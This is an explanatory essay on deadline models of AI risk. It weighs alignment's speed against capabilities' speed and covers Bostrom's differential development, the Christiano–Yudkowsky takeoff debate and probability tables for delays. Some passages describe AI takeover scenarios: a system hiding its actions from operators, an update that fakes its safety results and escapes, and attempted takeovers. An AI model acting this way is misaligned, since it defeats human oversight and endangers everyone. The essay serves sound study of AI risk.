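# Deadline models of AI risk: when alignment's relative speed matters more than its absolute progress

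## Alignment, capabilities and the question of speed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check that they do. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or run a task for days without help. People who worry about advanced AI generally want alignment research to keep up with capabilities research, but "keeping up" can mean several things, and models of AI risk differ on which one matters. In some models, alignment has a deadline. It has to be ready before AI reaches a danger threshold, the level of capability at which an unaligned system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. In others, harm builds up with exposure and there is no decisive date. The choice of model can change whether slowing AI development, funding more safety research or publishing a result looks wise or harmful.

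An alignment researcher might study a model's internal workings to find out why it gave a certain answer, or test whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being watched. A capabilities researcher might look for a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes the two kinds of research by their effects, with capability research advancing the frontier and safety research building knowledge that reduces later hazard. "Safety research" is a broader term than "alignment research" because it also includes work against misuse, and most published figures are for safety rather than for alignment alone.

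### Work that advances both

Some projects belong to both alignment and capabilities research, such as AI research agents, which are models that plan and carry out long research tasks with little help. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Better agents of this kind speed up safety research, but they can also search for better training methods. Anthropic already uses Claude for its AI research generally. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, as Soni reported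 in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anyone who wants to measure progress in alignment and capabilities has to decide how to classify work that advances both. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow AI by moving computing power ("compute") away from capabilities research, and they count as capabilities work anything that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. The definition is strict because a company under such a limit would gain by relabelling its projects. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact classification, and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. They note that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company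 does as a capabilities activity, but that would leave companies no room to spend compute on safety.

Anthropic follows a similar convention in its own accounts, classifying work as capability if it advances safety and capability equally. Published figures therefore tend to understate safety work. For a question about speed, it would be more useful to know how much each field gains from a shared project, but none of these rules measures that.

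### How large the two fields are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, is the latest detailed count of people working on AI safety. It lists the organisations known to work in the field and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one. It estimates a total of about 600 in technical safety research, which includes alignment, and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 and 100.

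The figure of 600 is a rough estimate. For each organisation, the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". The count mostly leaves out staff who do some safety work alongside another job, which matters most at the large companies. The post lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one commenter put the DeepMind team above 40. Another reader noticed that the author's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total was therefore 50–100% too low, which would put the real number between 900 and 1,200. However, the list also includes some security firms and forecasters whose work is at best on the edge of alignment, which may inflate the total.

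There seems to be no comparable count of capabilities researchers. The nearest substitute is company headcounts. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing, as reported by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That number is a poor substitute because it covers every role, from sales to safety research, at only one of several companies. Growth rates are a little more informative. The 2025 count implies that technical safety staff grew by 21% a year, and a commenter estimated 30–40% for capabilities research. If both rates are right, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher falls by roughly 7–14% a year, even though the safety field is growing.

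Money is harder to count than people. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers with figures up to mid-2026, lists philanthropic funding that adds up to roughly $0.55 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total. Some grants appear twice because one funder passes money to another, and several of the 2026 entries are extrapolations. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy is double what it moved in the first half of the year. Much of the money also goes to work other than alignment, including policy and, at the OpenAI Foundation, biosecurity. This funding is also insecure. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that the main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a fall in the value of AI companies would cut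 safety budgets too.

These sums leave out what AI companies spend on safety. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no such figure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports a share of compute instead. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the compute that the company used for AI research and development, and 12% of the part that AI agents directed. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training large models. Safety's share of staff could therefore be much larger than its share of compute.

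The available spending figures for capabilities research are all too broad. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Part of that money pays for running Claude for customers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives an even broader figure of $285.9 billion for private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, which covers AI businesses of every kind.

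All philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025 equaled about 8% of one company's computing bill for that year. The comparison is crude because it omits the companies' own safety budgets, but only very large corrections would bring funding for safety close to funding for capabilities.

### Researcher-years, calendar years and lead

Headcounts and budgets measure what goes into research. Arguments about speed need other quantities, and writers often slide between them.

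Technical safety research had about 600 full-time researchers in 2025, so it does about 600 researcher-years of work per year. If a donor doubled the field overnight to 1,200 equally skilled people, it would do 600 extra researcher-years of work over the next twelve months. If governments instead delayed the next generation of AI by twelve months, the field at its original size would also do 600 extra researcher-years of work before that generation arrived. But only the delay would give researchers an extra calendar year. The value of that year depends on how much of the research is serial work, whose steps must be done in order, so that adding people does not shorten it.

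Total hours of work can differ greatly from calendar time, as with Anthropic's nine agents. They worked 800 hours in total, or about 89 hours each. If they ran in parallel without a break, they finished in under four days. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours. On those assumptions, the agents did ten times as many hours of work in roughly half the calendar time, although an hour of an agent's work may not equal an hour of a person's.

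Alignment's lead over capabilities is the time between the date when methods for aligning a given kind of system are ready and the date when developers can build that system. If the methods are ready in 2031 and the system arrives in 2033, alignment is two years ahead; if the system arrives in 2029, alignment is two years behind. The lead can grow even if alignment researchers work no faster, because a chip shortage may delay the system. It can also shrink in a year when they learn more than ever, if capabilities researchers have sped up by more.

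Absolute progress is how much alignment knowledge exists, regardless of progress in capabilities. Relative speed is the speed of alignment research divided by the speed of capabilities research. Hiring more alignment researchers should raise absolute progress. It also raises relative speed, unless it speeds up capabilities research too or capabilities companies expand at the same rate.

The difference matters even within a single company. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. The extra compute can come from customers or from capability research, and safety research gets the same direct boost either way. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge more time to build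 up before each one. The delay also exposes society to existing systems for longer.

### The order in which technologies arrive

The best-known proposal about relative timing comes from a 2002 paper on existential risks by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nielsen (2024) goes through the passage paragraph by paragraph in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom began with the weakness of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and possibly in what order.

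He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all any that protect people against the dangers of other technologies. In nanotechnology, for example, defence systems should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive weapons. In biotechnology, vaccines, drugs and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

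In this argument, the order in which technologies arrive matters far more than the overall pace of technology. Bostrom concluded from this that a development that advances offence and defence equally is neutral for security. He made an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible", because it could widen their advantage over potential enemies.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later applied the idea to AI. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, they recommend that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that people develop safe superhuman AI before arbitrary superhuman AI. They called this differential intellectual progress because they thought a good outcome also depended on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. But faster progress on safety does not guarantee that safe AI comes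 first, because safety research could still finish second if it started later or has further to go.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. Many analysts argued that the American "Star Wars" missile shield, though it looked defensive, would make a first strike more tempting. Superintelligence is even harder to classify. In 2002 Bostrom listed it among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects few people would now see it that way. Nielsen also thinks the 2002 paper dismissed bans too quickly, since a front-door lock is useful even though it will not stop a determined burglar. Convergence Analysis tentatively favours promoting protective work over restricting dangerous work, arguing that restrictions provoke more resistance.

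### A result that helps both fields

A hypothetical group of five alignment researchers studies AI research agents. The agents make mistakes that are slow to find, so the people who use them spend much of their time checking. The group discovers a quick way to catch most of the mistakes. With it, either an alignment team or a capabilities team could finish a twelve-month project in eight months.

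One member of the group wants to publish. Alignment researchers everywhere would then know more at the end of next year, and of the year after, than they otherwise would. The method itself is alignment knowledge, because catching an agent's mistakes is part of checking that AI systems do what their developers intend, and publishing would make it available sooner.

Her colleague accepts all of this but wants to wait. He says capabilities research would speed up by the same factor, so alignment's relative speed would not change and the danger threshold would arrive sooner. By Bostrom's reckoning, that is neutral at best. It could be worse, because capabilities teams may have more use for the method. In Anthropic's sample week, about 88% of the compute that agents directed went to work the company did not count as safety.

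She answers that he is leaving out everything alignment researchers would learn, and he replies that they would have less time to learn it. Neither disputes the other's estimate of what the method can do. The draft of the paper is already finished, but they disagree about whether absolute progress or relative speed should decide the matter.

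## The deadline model

The colleague who wants to hold the paper back is thinking of a deadline that the new method would bring closer. Many arguments about AI risk have this structure, and two symbols are enough to state it exactly.

T_C, the danger date, is when capabilities cross the danger threshold. T_A is when alignment is ready for a system at that threshold. In the deadline model, the outcome is good if T_A comes before T_C and catastrophic otherwise. The size of the gap makes no difference, so alignment being ready twelve years early is no better than two years early, and one year late is as bad as nobody ever having worked on it.

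The rule can also be stated in terms of knowledge. Aligning a system at the danger threshold requires some amount of alignment knowledge, K, and T_A is the date when people first have that much. The outcome depends on whether they have it by T_C, so in this model absolute progress matters only up to K and only if it comes in time.

The model rests on four premises:

- A danger threshold exists, and it is fairly sharp.
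- Failure beyond it is irreversible.
- The amount of alignment needed is fixed.
- Falling just short of that amount earns nothing.

The best-known defenders of this picture are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. Neither uses the symbols, but Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) comes close to stating the model. In a passage that *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* quotes, he describes alignment as a problem with a time limit, because actors with less and less computing power will become able to build an AI that destroys the world. If the leading powers all hold back, they only delay the limit. Yudkowsky does allow in *AGI Ruin* that ordinary human science might solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

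Lawfare's review of the book found its central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Most objections to the four premises are attempts to answer one of these questions.

### A sharp threshold

The deadline model assumes that AI goes from safe to dangerous quickly. If the danger rose from negligible to nearly certain in three months, a single date would describe the change well. If the same rise took ten years, there would be no single date to aim for, and people could watch small failures turn into larger ones.

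Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued about this with Yudkowsky in an online chat in September 2021. Christiano expects AI to become more useful gradually. He thinks that before anyone can build an extremely powerful system, somebody will have built a slightly worse one and put it to work. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, he expects its impact to take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Later doublings could come faster, perhaps after six months and then three.

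Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

Yudkowsky replied that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. His example was a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom sets off a certain average number of further splits. If that number is 0.999, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 rounds and eventually dies out. If it is 1.001, the reaction grows by about the same factor and continues to grow without limit. He made a similar point about deception. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it if it didn't. A small gain in skill could let it hide everything, which would remove that reason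 and could greatly change its behaviour.

He also thought the economic test was irrelevant. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI out of much of the economy, so growth might stay near 5% a year until the day everyone died.

The two are closer on speed than this suggests. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that an AI takeover could look like an abrupt coup, and that AI may go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years or even months. But he finds a hard threshold implausible. He argues that AI systems will get gradually better at improving themselves, and that by the time one could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. That research would include alignment, so T_A would move too.

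The record since then favours Christiano on capabilities. The sharp gain Yudkowsky expected had not happened when *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* appeared, although companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. But one commenter there pointed out that capability can rise at a constant rate while danger stays near zero and then climbs steeply. He imagined several releases that pass their safety tests, followed by a minor update that fakes its results and escapes. Another commenter reported that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff, by his own test, a 40% chance. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance around the time of the debate.

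The deadline model requires only a short transition from failures people survive to failures they don't, not a sudden jump in capabilities. A record of smooth progress in harmless systems is weak evidence about how short that transition will be. It is better evidence that developers will be able to study systems close to the threshold. Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on something like this when it assumes "approximate continuity" in AI progress. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the plan, discusses this assumption in Filan (2025), *45 - Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*.

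Another objection is that AI will cross many thresholds at different times. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), current systems range from middle-school to graduate level depending on the subject, and industries will adopt them unevenly. That makes a general "level of AI" hard to define. The objection is weaker for the danger threshold, because AI would cross it with just one sufficiently dangerous combination of skills.

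### A failure nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and After, when it could if it preferred to. Before, developers can test the AI, fail and try again. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, argues that developers have to align the AI Before, and that the alignment must then hold After, in conditions where they could never test it. It compares this to choosing a dictator by first making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town, where he may behave well only because the townspeople can still beat him up.

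Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but disagrees that people can learn little before it, because researchers can already build toy models of alignment failures and study deception in weak systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in conditions that are less dangerous but similar enough. He says this might fail with AI, because a misaligned system could work against the tests.

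Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answered that he had never denied the value of earlier experience, only questioned whether it would be enough. Before the Mars Observer, NASA had flown other probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics exactly. NASA still lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and built up during the eleven-month flight. Several commenters replied that the remaining disagreement is over how much of what researchers learn from weaker AI carries over to stronger AI. They are right that stories about space probes cannot settle this, but the stories do show that people can have only one try at a problem even after practising many of its parts.

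A developer might also hope to fix a misaligned system after building it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes safeguards for catching and correcting misalignment even if nobody has solved alignment. If such safeguards are easier to develop than a full solution, they bring T_A forward, because developers then only need to be ready to notice and repair a mistake. The remaining danger is that a mistake could prevent its own repair, as in Yudkowsky's other space probe example, the Viking 1 lander. Engineers had designed the lander to accept software updates from Earth, but in November 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so no later correction could reach it.

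The danger threshold also depends on the world around the AI. Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it together, but only if they coordinated or happened to seek power within the same period. Carlsmith thinks people can and should try to keep any single AI from reaching this position by keeping everyone else strong enough to resist. He is less hopeful about groups, because people may come to depend on some AIs to restrain others. In the deadline model, better defences raise the threshold and delay T_C, even if capabilities research does not slow down.

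A failed takeover might give a warning. One participant in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* granted that an AI with a 10% chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway if it expected stronger AIs to surpass it. If it failed, people would learn something without losing everything. But an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a new situation, and the earlier attempt might not show how it would behave.

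### A fixed requirement

According to *AGI Ruin*, people have to solve alignment at some minimum level of strength and difficulty, and cannot all work on safer, weaker problems instead. Nobody knows what that minimum is. Christiano points out that society has spent very little effort on the problem so far, so the failures of one small institute are poor evidence of how hard it is. The model still works when K is unknown, but T_A becomes uncertain.

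A requirement that changes as AI develops is harder to fit into the deadline model. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually increases, so that no method has to work across a drastic leap. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* likewise argues that the techniques that worked on GPT-3 did not have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only had to handle the change from each model to the next.

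Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one of these steps will be different in kind, because the AI will have its first real opportunity to take over. They compare this to Newton's mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but fails near the speed of light. The warning signs were small before anyone understood why, such as a slight irregularity in Mercury's orbit. The analogy makes a hidden failure easy to imagine, but it does not show that alignment methods have one.

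Some critics doubt that there is any solution to complete. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expects safety to come from several layers of defence and from work both before and after deployment, rather than from a single brilliant idea. The model could still define T_A as the date on which enough safeguards are in place, though that date is less clear-cut than the date of a discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a harder problem for the model in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that catastrophic risks could arise at several stages of AI development, including long after the first human-level system. If so, a developer who met one deadline would then face others.

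### No credit for a near miss

Under the deadline model, having 99% of K is worth no more than having none of it. Yudkowsky's comparison to space probes fits this premise well, since the Mars Observer almost worked but was still lost.

Partial progress can still be valuable under this premise, because nobody knows how much knowledge alignment requires. Suppose the requirement is somewhere between 50 and 150 units, with every amount equally likely. Success is still all or nothing, but each unit gained between 50 and 150 raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Partial work is nearly worthless only if the requirement is almost certainly far out of reach.

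The philosopher William MacAskill disagrees with the book on roughly this point. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours many technical and political measures that each help a little. He asks how anyone can be confident that such work will be insufficient, especially if near-human AI helps with it. One critic asked in return how anyone can be confident that it will suffice. MacAskill's strategy makes sense even without that confidence, as long as the extra work has a reasonable chance of making the difference. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* similarly rejects the idea that, because nobody has yet worked out how to align powerful AI, humanity is doomed if it arrives soon.

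### From one deadline to a series

In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith offers a version of the model that does not need a single threshold. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range as both move.

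Developers must learn to build systems at each level of capability safely before they build them, so each level has two dates, one for learning how and one for building. In the tenth essay of the series, Carlsmith says that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure the next stage's systems will not destroy humanity. AI may do most of the alignment research by then, but he thinks the amount of time it has will still matter.

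Developers would need a very high chance of success at each step to get through a long series. If there were ten dangerous steps and developers had an independent 95% chance of getting through each, they would have only about a 60% chance of getting through them all. With a 99% chance at each step, the figure would be about 90%. Real steps would not be independent, because a method that works at one level is more likely to work at the next. Early steps are also less dangerous, and developers can learn from failures there. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, similarly expects a finite number of rounds, each with some chance of an irreversible catastrophe, until people can hand the problem over to AIs that will manage it properly. He thinks preparation with weaker AIs can substantially change the odds.

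Carlsmith lists three things that help a developer stay in range. Safety progress extends the range, capability restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation lets the developer see where both are. The simple deadline model leaves out evaluation and assumes everyone knows T_C, but in practice a company might cross the danger threshold without noticing.

Having several developers makes matters worse, because a careful company can stay within its safety range while a competitor leaves its own. For humanity as a whole, T_C is therefore set by the first developer to leave its range. A company that is six months ahead can use those months for safety work without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It can do this only once, and must then match its rivals' pace, drop out of the race or persuade them to slow down too.

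"Alignment escape velocity" is a related idea about how developers could keep meeting such deadlines. They would start with practical methods that work on current systems, even without a complete theory of alignment, and use those systems to help develop methods for the next generation before building it. Carlsmith's condition is that the safety range stays ahead, by whatever means. Escape velocity adds a mechanism, in which each generation of aligned AI does enough of the work to keep the range ahead for the next generation.

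Suppose that a new generation of AI arrives every twelve months and that aligning it takes ten, which leaves developers two months to spare. If AI speeds up capabilities research so that the next generation arrives in six months, alignment work must speed up too. The process continues if aligning that generation takes five months, but if it takes seven, the process fails unless developers wait. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automating AI research would produce three to five years of progress, at current rates, in one year. A step that now takes twelve months would then take about two and a half to four months. Escape velocity is therefore most plausible if takeoff is slow, and even then it would probably require developers to agree not to build systems that they cannot yet align.

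### What a year is worth

Nobody knows T_A or T_C, so the value of a delay has to be measured by how much it changes the probability that alignment is ready in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster expects alignment to be ready two years after the danger date, and that her uncertainty about the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years. She would get five years if her errors about the two dates were independent and had standard deviations of four and three years, because the squares of the standard deviations add (16 + 9 = 25).

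Alignment comes first if the gap turns out at least two years better than she expects, or 0.4 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 34%. If governments delay capabilities by a year while alignment research continues as before, alignment is one year late on average, or 0.2 standard deviations, and its chance of coming first rises to about 42%.

If alignment is m years late on average, with a standard deviation of s years, the chance of success is Φ(−m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A one-year delay reduces m by 1. The results below use s = 5.

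| Expected position of alignment | Chance of success | Chance after a one-year delay | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years late | 0.13% | 0.26% | 0.1 |
| 10 years late | 2% | 4% | 1.3 |
| 5 years late | 16% | 21% | 5.3 |
| 2 years late | 34% | 42% | 7.6 |
| Level | 50% | 58% | 7.9 |
| 5 years early | 84% | 88% | 4.4 |
| 10 years early | 98% | 99% | 0.9 |

Delaying the deadline, T_C, by a year changes the outcome only if alignment would otherwise have missed it by less than a year. That is fairly likely when the race is close and very unlikely when either side is far ahead, so under the deadline model a year of delay is worth most in a close race. The same is true of a year saved on alignment, because reducing T_A by a year has exactly the same effect as increasing T_C by a year.

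The figure for the hopeless case depends heavily on how sure the forecaster is. If she still expects alignment to be 15 years late but doubles her standard deviation to ten years, a one-year delay adds 1.4 percentage points instead of 0.1. So someone who dismisses a short delay as useless is claiming both that alignment is far behind and that this estimate cannot be far wrong.

The table's figures also depend on the assumption that delaying capabilities leaves T_A unchanged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the opposing argument that alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study and to help with the work. If a one-year delay in capabilities also delayed alignment by six months, the lead would improve by only six months. In the example where alignment is two years late, the gain would fall from 7.6 points to 3.8.

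Later years of a delay can add far more to the chance of success than the first. If alignment is expected to be 15 years late, with a standard deviation of five years, a ten-year delay raises the chance of success from about 0.1% to 16%, and a 15-year delay raises it to 50%. The tenth year alone adds 4.4 points, because by then the race is closer. A pessimist can therefore see little use in a short pause and still support a very long one. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global halt, while MacAskill prefers many smaller measures. Both positions are compatible with the model if they estimate differently how far behind alignment is.

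## When only the ratio of the two speeds matters

T_A and T_C each depend on how much work a field has left and how fast it gets through that work. Let W_A be the alignment work left before people know enough to align a system at the danger threshold, and W_C the capabilities work left before developers can build one. Let v_A and v_C be the speeds of the two fields, in units of work per year. If both amounts are fixed and all of it is parallel work, alignment will be ready in W_A/v_A years and capabilities will cross the threshold in W_C/v_C years. Alignment comes first exactly when

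W_A/v_A < W_C/v_C,

which is the same as

v_A/v_C > W_A/W_C.

The left side is alignment's relative speed. The right side is the amount of alignment work left for each unit of capabilities work left.

Suppose alignment has 100 units left and completes 10 a year, while capabilities research has 1,000 left and completes 110 a year. Alignment will be ready in 10 years, but the danger date is 9.1 years away. Alignment's relative speed is 10/110, or about 0.09, and it needs to be more than 100/1,000, or 0.1, to meet the deadline. That would happen if alignment completed more than 11 units a year, or if capabilities research slowed to fewer than 100. Alignment can progress much more slowly than capabilities research and still be ready in time, because it has much less work left.

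If both speeds double, alignment is ready in 5 years and the danger date is about 4.5 years away, so alignment still comes too late. The same is true for any other multiple, because multiplying v_A and v_C by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. A temporary speed-up doesn't change the order either. If both fields work at double speed for three years and then return to normal, the ratio stays the same throughout.

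Uncertainty about the dates does not change this. The forecaster who expected alignment to be two years late, with a standard deviation of five years, gave it a 34% chance of coming first. If both fields worked twice as fast, she would expect it to be one year late, with a standard deviation of two and a half years. The expected delay is 0.4 standard deviations in both cases, so the chance is still 34%.

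### Christiano's argument that a uniform speed-up is neutral

In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that slow economic growth might be good news for alignment, because he thought alignment depended more on serial work than capabilities research did. Christiano disagreed, replying that "speeding up everything is neutral", so the effect of growth depends on what it does not speed up.

Christiano thought growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do, including science, education and better government, but not ageing or natural disasters. It also speeds up wars, accidents and the depletion of resources, but 1% more economic activity brings less than 1% more of them. A faster-growing world would therefore have fewer wars before reaching any given level of technology. People would also learn more in a lifetime, because they would not age any faster. Since people are mostly trying to do good things,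 he expected the overall effect of growth to be positive.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete scenario in which any of this would help with AI. Christiano imagined somebody deciding whether to run an AI or wait, and choosing correctly because better education and public debate had made people more responsive to good arguments. Yudkowsky answered that growth would also bring that decision forward, leaving less time to think about it. He suggested asking whether alignment would be in a better position if the progress of 1913 to 2013 had taken ten fewer years, so that the world reached the same level of development in 2003, but they did not settle the question.

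Christiano made a more general version of the argument in an essay on progress. He wrote that people create nearly all the problems that could permanently change human affairs, so faster progress brings those problems forward at almost the same rate as it improves people's ability to cope. In the comments he put the combined risk from natural disasters and contact with aliens below 0.01% a year. With so little danger from outside, he saw little reason to hurry and considered the relative rates of different kinds of progress much more important than the overall rate.

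Christiano applied this to AI in an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Robert Wiblin asked whether people should be happy if all AI progress, both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano said that it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective" because it would mostly make everything happen sooner. He expected some smaller effects, such as changes in how much computing hardware and political change there would be before powerful AI arrived, but found them hard to reason about. He thought a uniform speed-up would make little net difference over the long term, but that faster AI looked reasonably good for the welfare of people and animals over the next hundred years.

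A uniform speed-up can therefore matter a great deal even if it doesn't change which field finishes first. In the example above, it brings the catastrophe forward from about nine years away to four and a half, so everyone alive loses four and a half years. If alignment were going to finish first, the speed-up would bring the benefits of AI forward instead. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* gives those benefits as its main reason for speeding AI up, since billions of people alive today could gain from faster medical progress and greater prosperity.

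Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) calculates how advancing every kind of progress by a year would affect humanity's whole future. If humanity will end on a fixed calendar date, such as from an asteroid impact, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final, presumably higher, quality. If progress itself causes the end, through a technology that destroys its inventors, the end also comes a year sooner, so people lose a year and get nothing in return. The paper compares this to skipping an early track on an album that gets steadily better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. An AI catastrophe at the danger threshold would be an end of this second kind.

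### Clocks that do not speed up

The ratio condition fails if part of the work runs on calendar time. Suppose alignment needs ten years, and three of them go to work that faster research cannot shorten, such as setting up a regulator and getting companies to comply. Or suppose three of the 9.1 years before the danger date go to building chip factories. The table shows what happens in each case if all the other work goes twice as fast.

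| What stays on calendar time | Alignment ready in | Danger date in | Alignment's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | 0.5 years late |
| Three years of alignment's time | 6.5 years | 4.5 years | 2.0 years late |
| Three years of capabilities' time | 5.0 years | 6.0 years | 1.0 year early |

Without the speed-up, alignment would be 0.9 years late in all three cases. Whether the speed-up helps depends on which field has more work that cannot be sped up.

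Politics and institutions are the usual examples on alignment's side. Wiblin (2025), *Will MacAskill on AI causing a “century in a decade”*, raises the concern that AI could compress centuries of technological development into a few years, while institutions and human decision-making adapt much more slowly. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on a 2015 conversation, Christiano similarly worried that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI. But he also thought AI might help with other threats to humanity's survival, and he was highly uncertain about the overall effect.

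Chip construction is a contrasting example. In the 2019 interview, Christiano said the hardware industry needs a lot of capital and experimentation and would struggle to absorb twice the investment. He and Wiblin agreed that it also has long lags. If AI developers already use the available computing power well, further progress has to wait for more chips and should be fairly steady. If they fall behind in using it, progress may come in a burst later, when investors realise what AI can do and pay to use all that hardware at once. Christiano saw this as perhaps the best reason to want faster AI progress now. The same argument applies to a pause that stops AI research but lets chip production continue, because developers could catch up quickly when the pause ends.

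A head start can also change the result. The ratio condition already covers a head start in completed work, because that reduces the work remaining. It does not cover one field getting a new tool earlier, because the speed-up is then not uniform, even if the tool is equally useful to both fields. Suppose a tool doubles the speed of both fields, but capabilities researchers get it now and alignment researchers get it a year later. Alignment spends the first year at its old speed and is ready in 5.5 years instead of 5, so it is about a year late instead of half a year.

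Alignment's lead over capabilities also shrinks in calendar time when both speed up by the same factor. If alignment methods were going to be ready two years before the danger date, doubling both speeds would cut that lead to one year. The simple deadline model counts either lead as success, but if companies needed eighteen months to build the methods into their systems, only the two-year lead would be long enough.

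Finally, some work cannot be divided. Doubling the number of researchers in both fields doubles the speed of parallel work but does little for serial work, so the field with more serial work falls behind. A tool that helps each researcher think faster would not have this problem.

Hiring can also change the ratio, because new researchers may split between the two fields in different proportions from existing ones. Christiano compared the present with a world that had twice as many people in machine learning, half of whom cared about AI's long-term effects. He said the larger field would be a good trade, even though it would leave less time to work on alignment. He argued that the average AI project by definition contributes almost nothing to alignment's relative progress, since doing more of everything only makes everything happen sooner, though a particular person or project can be far from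 average.

### Comparing the years each field saves

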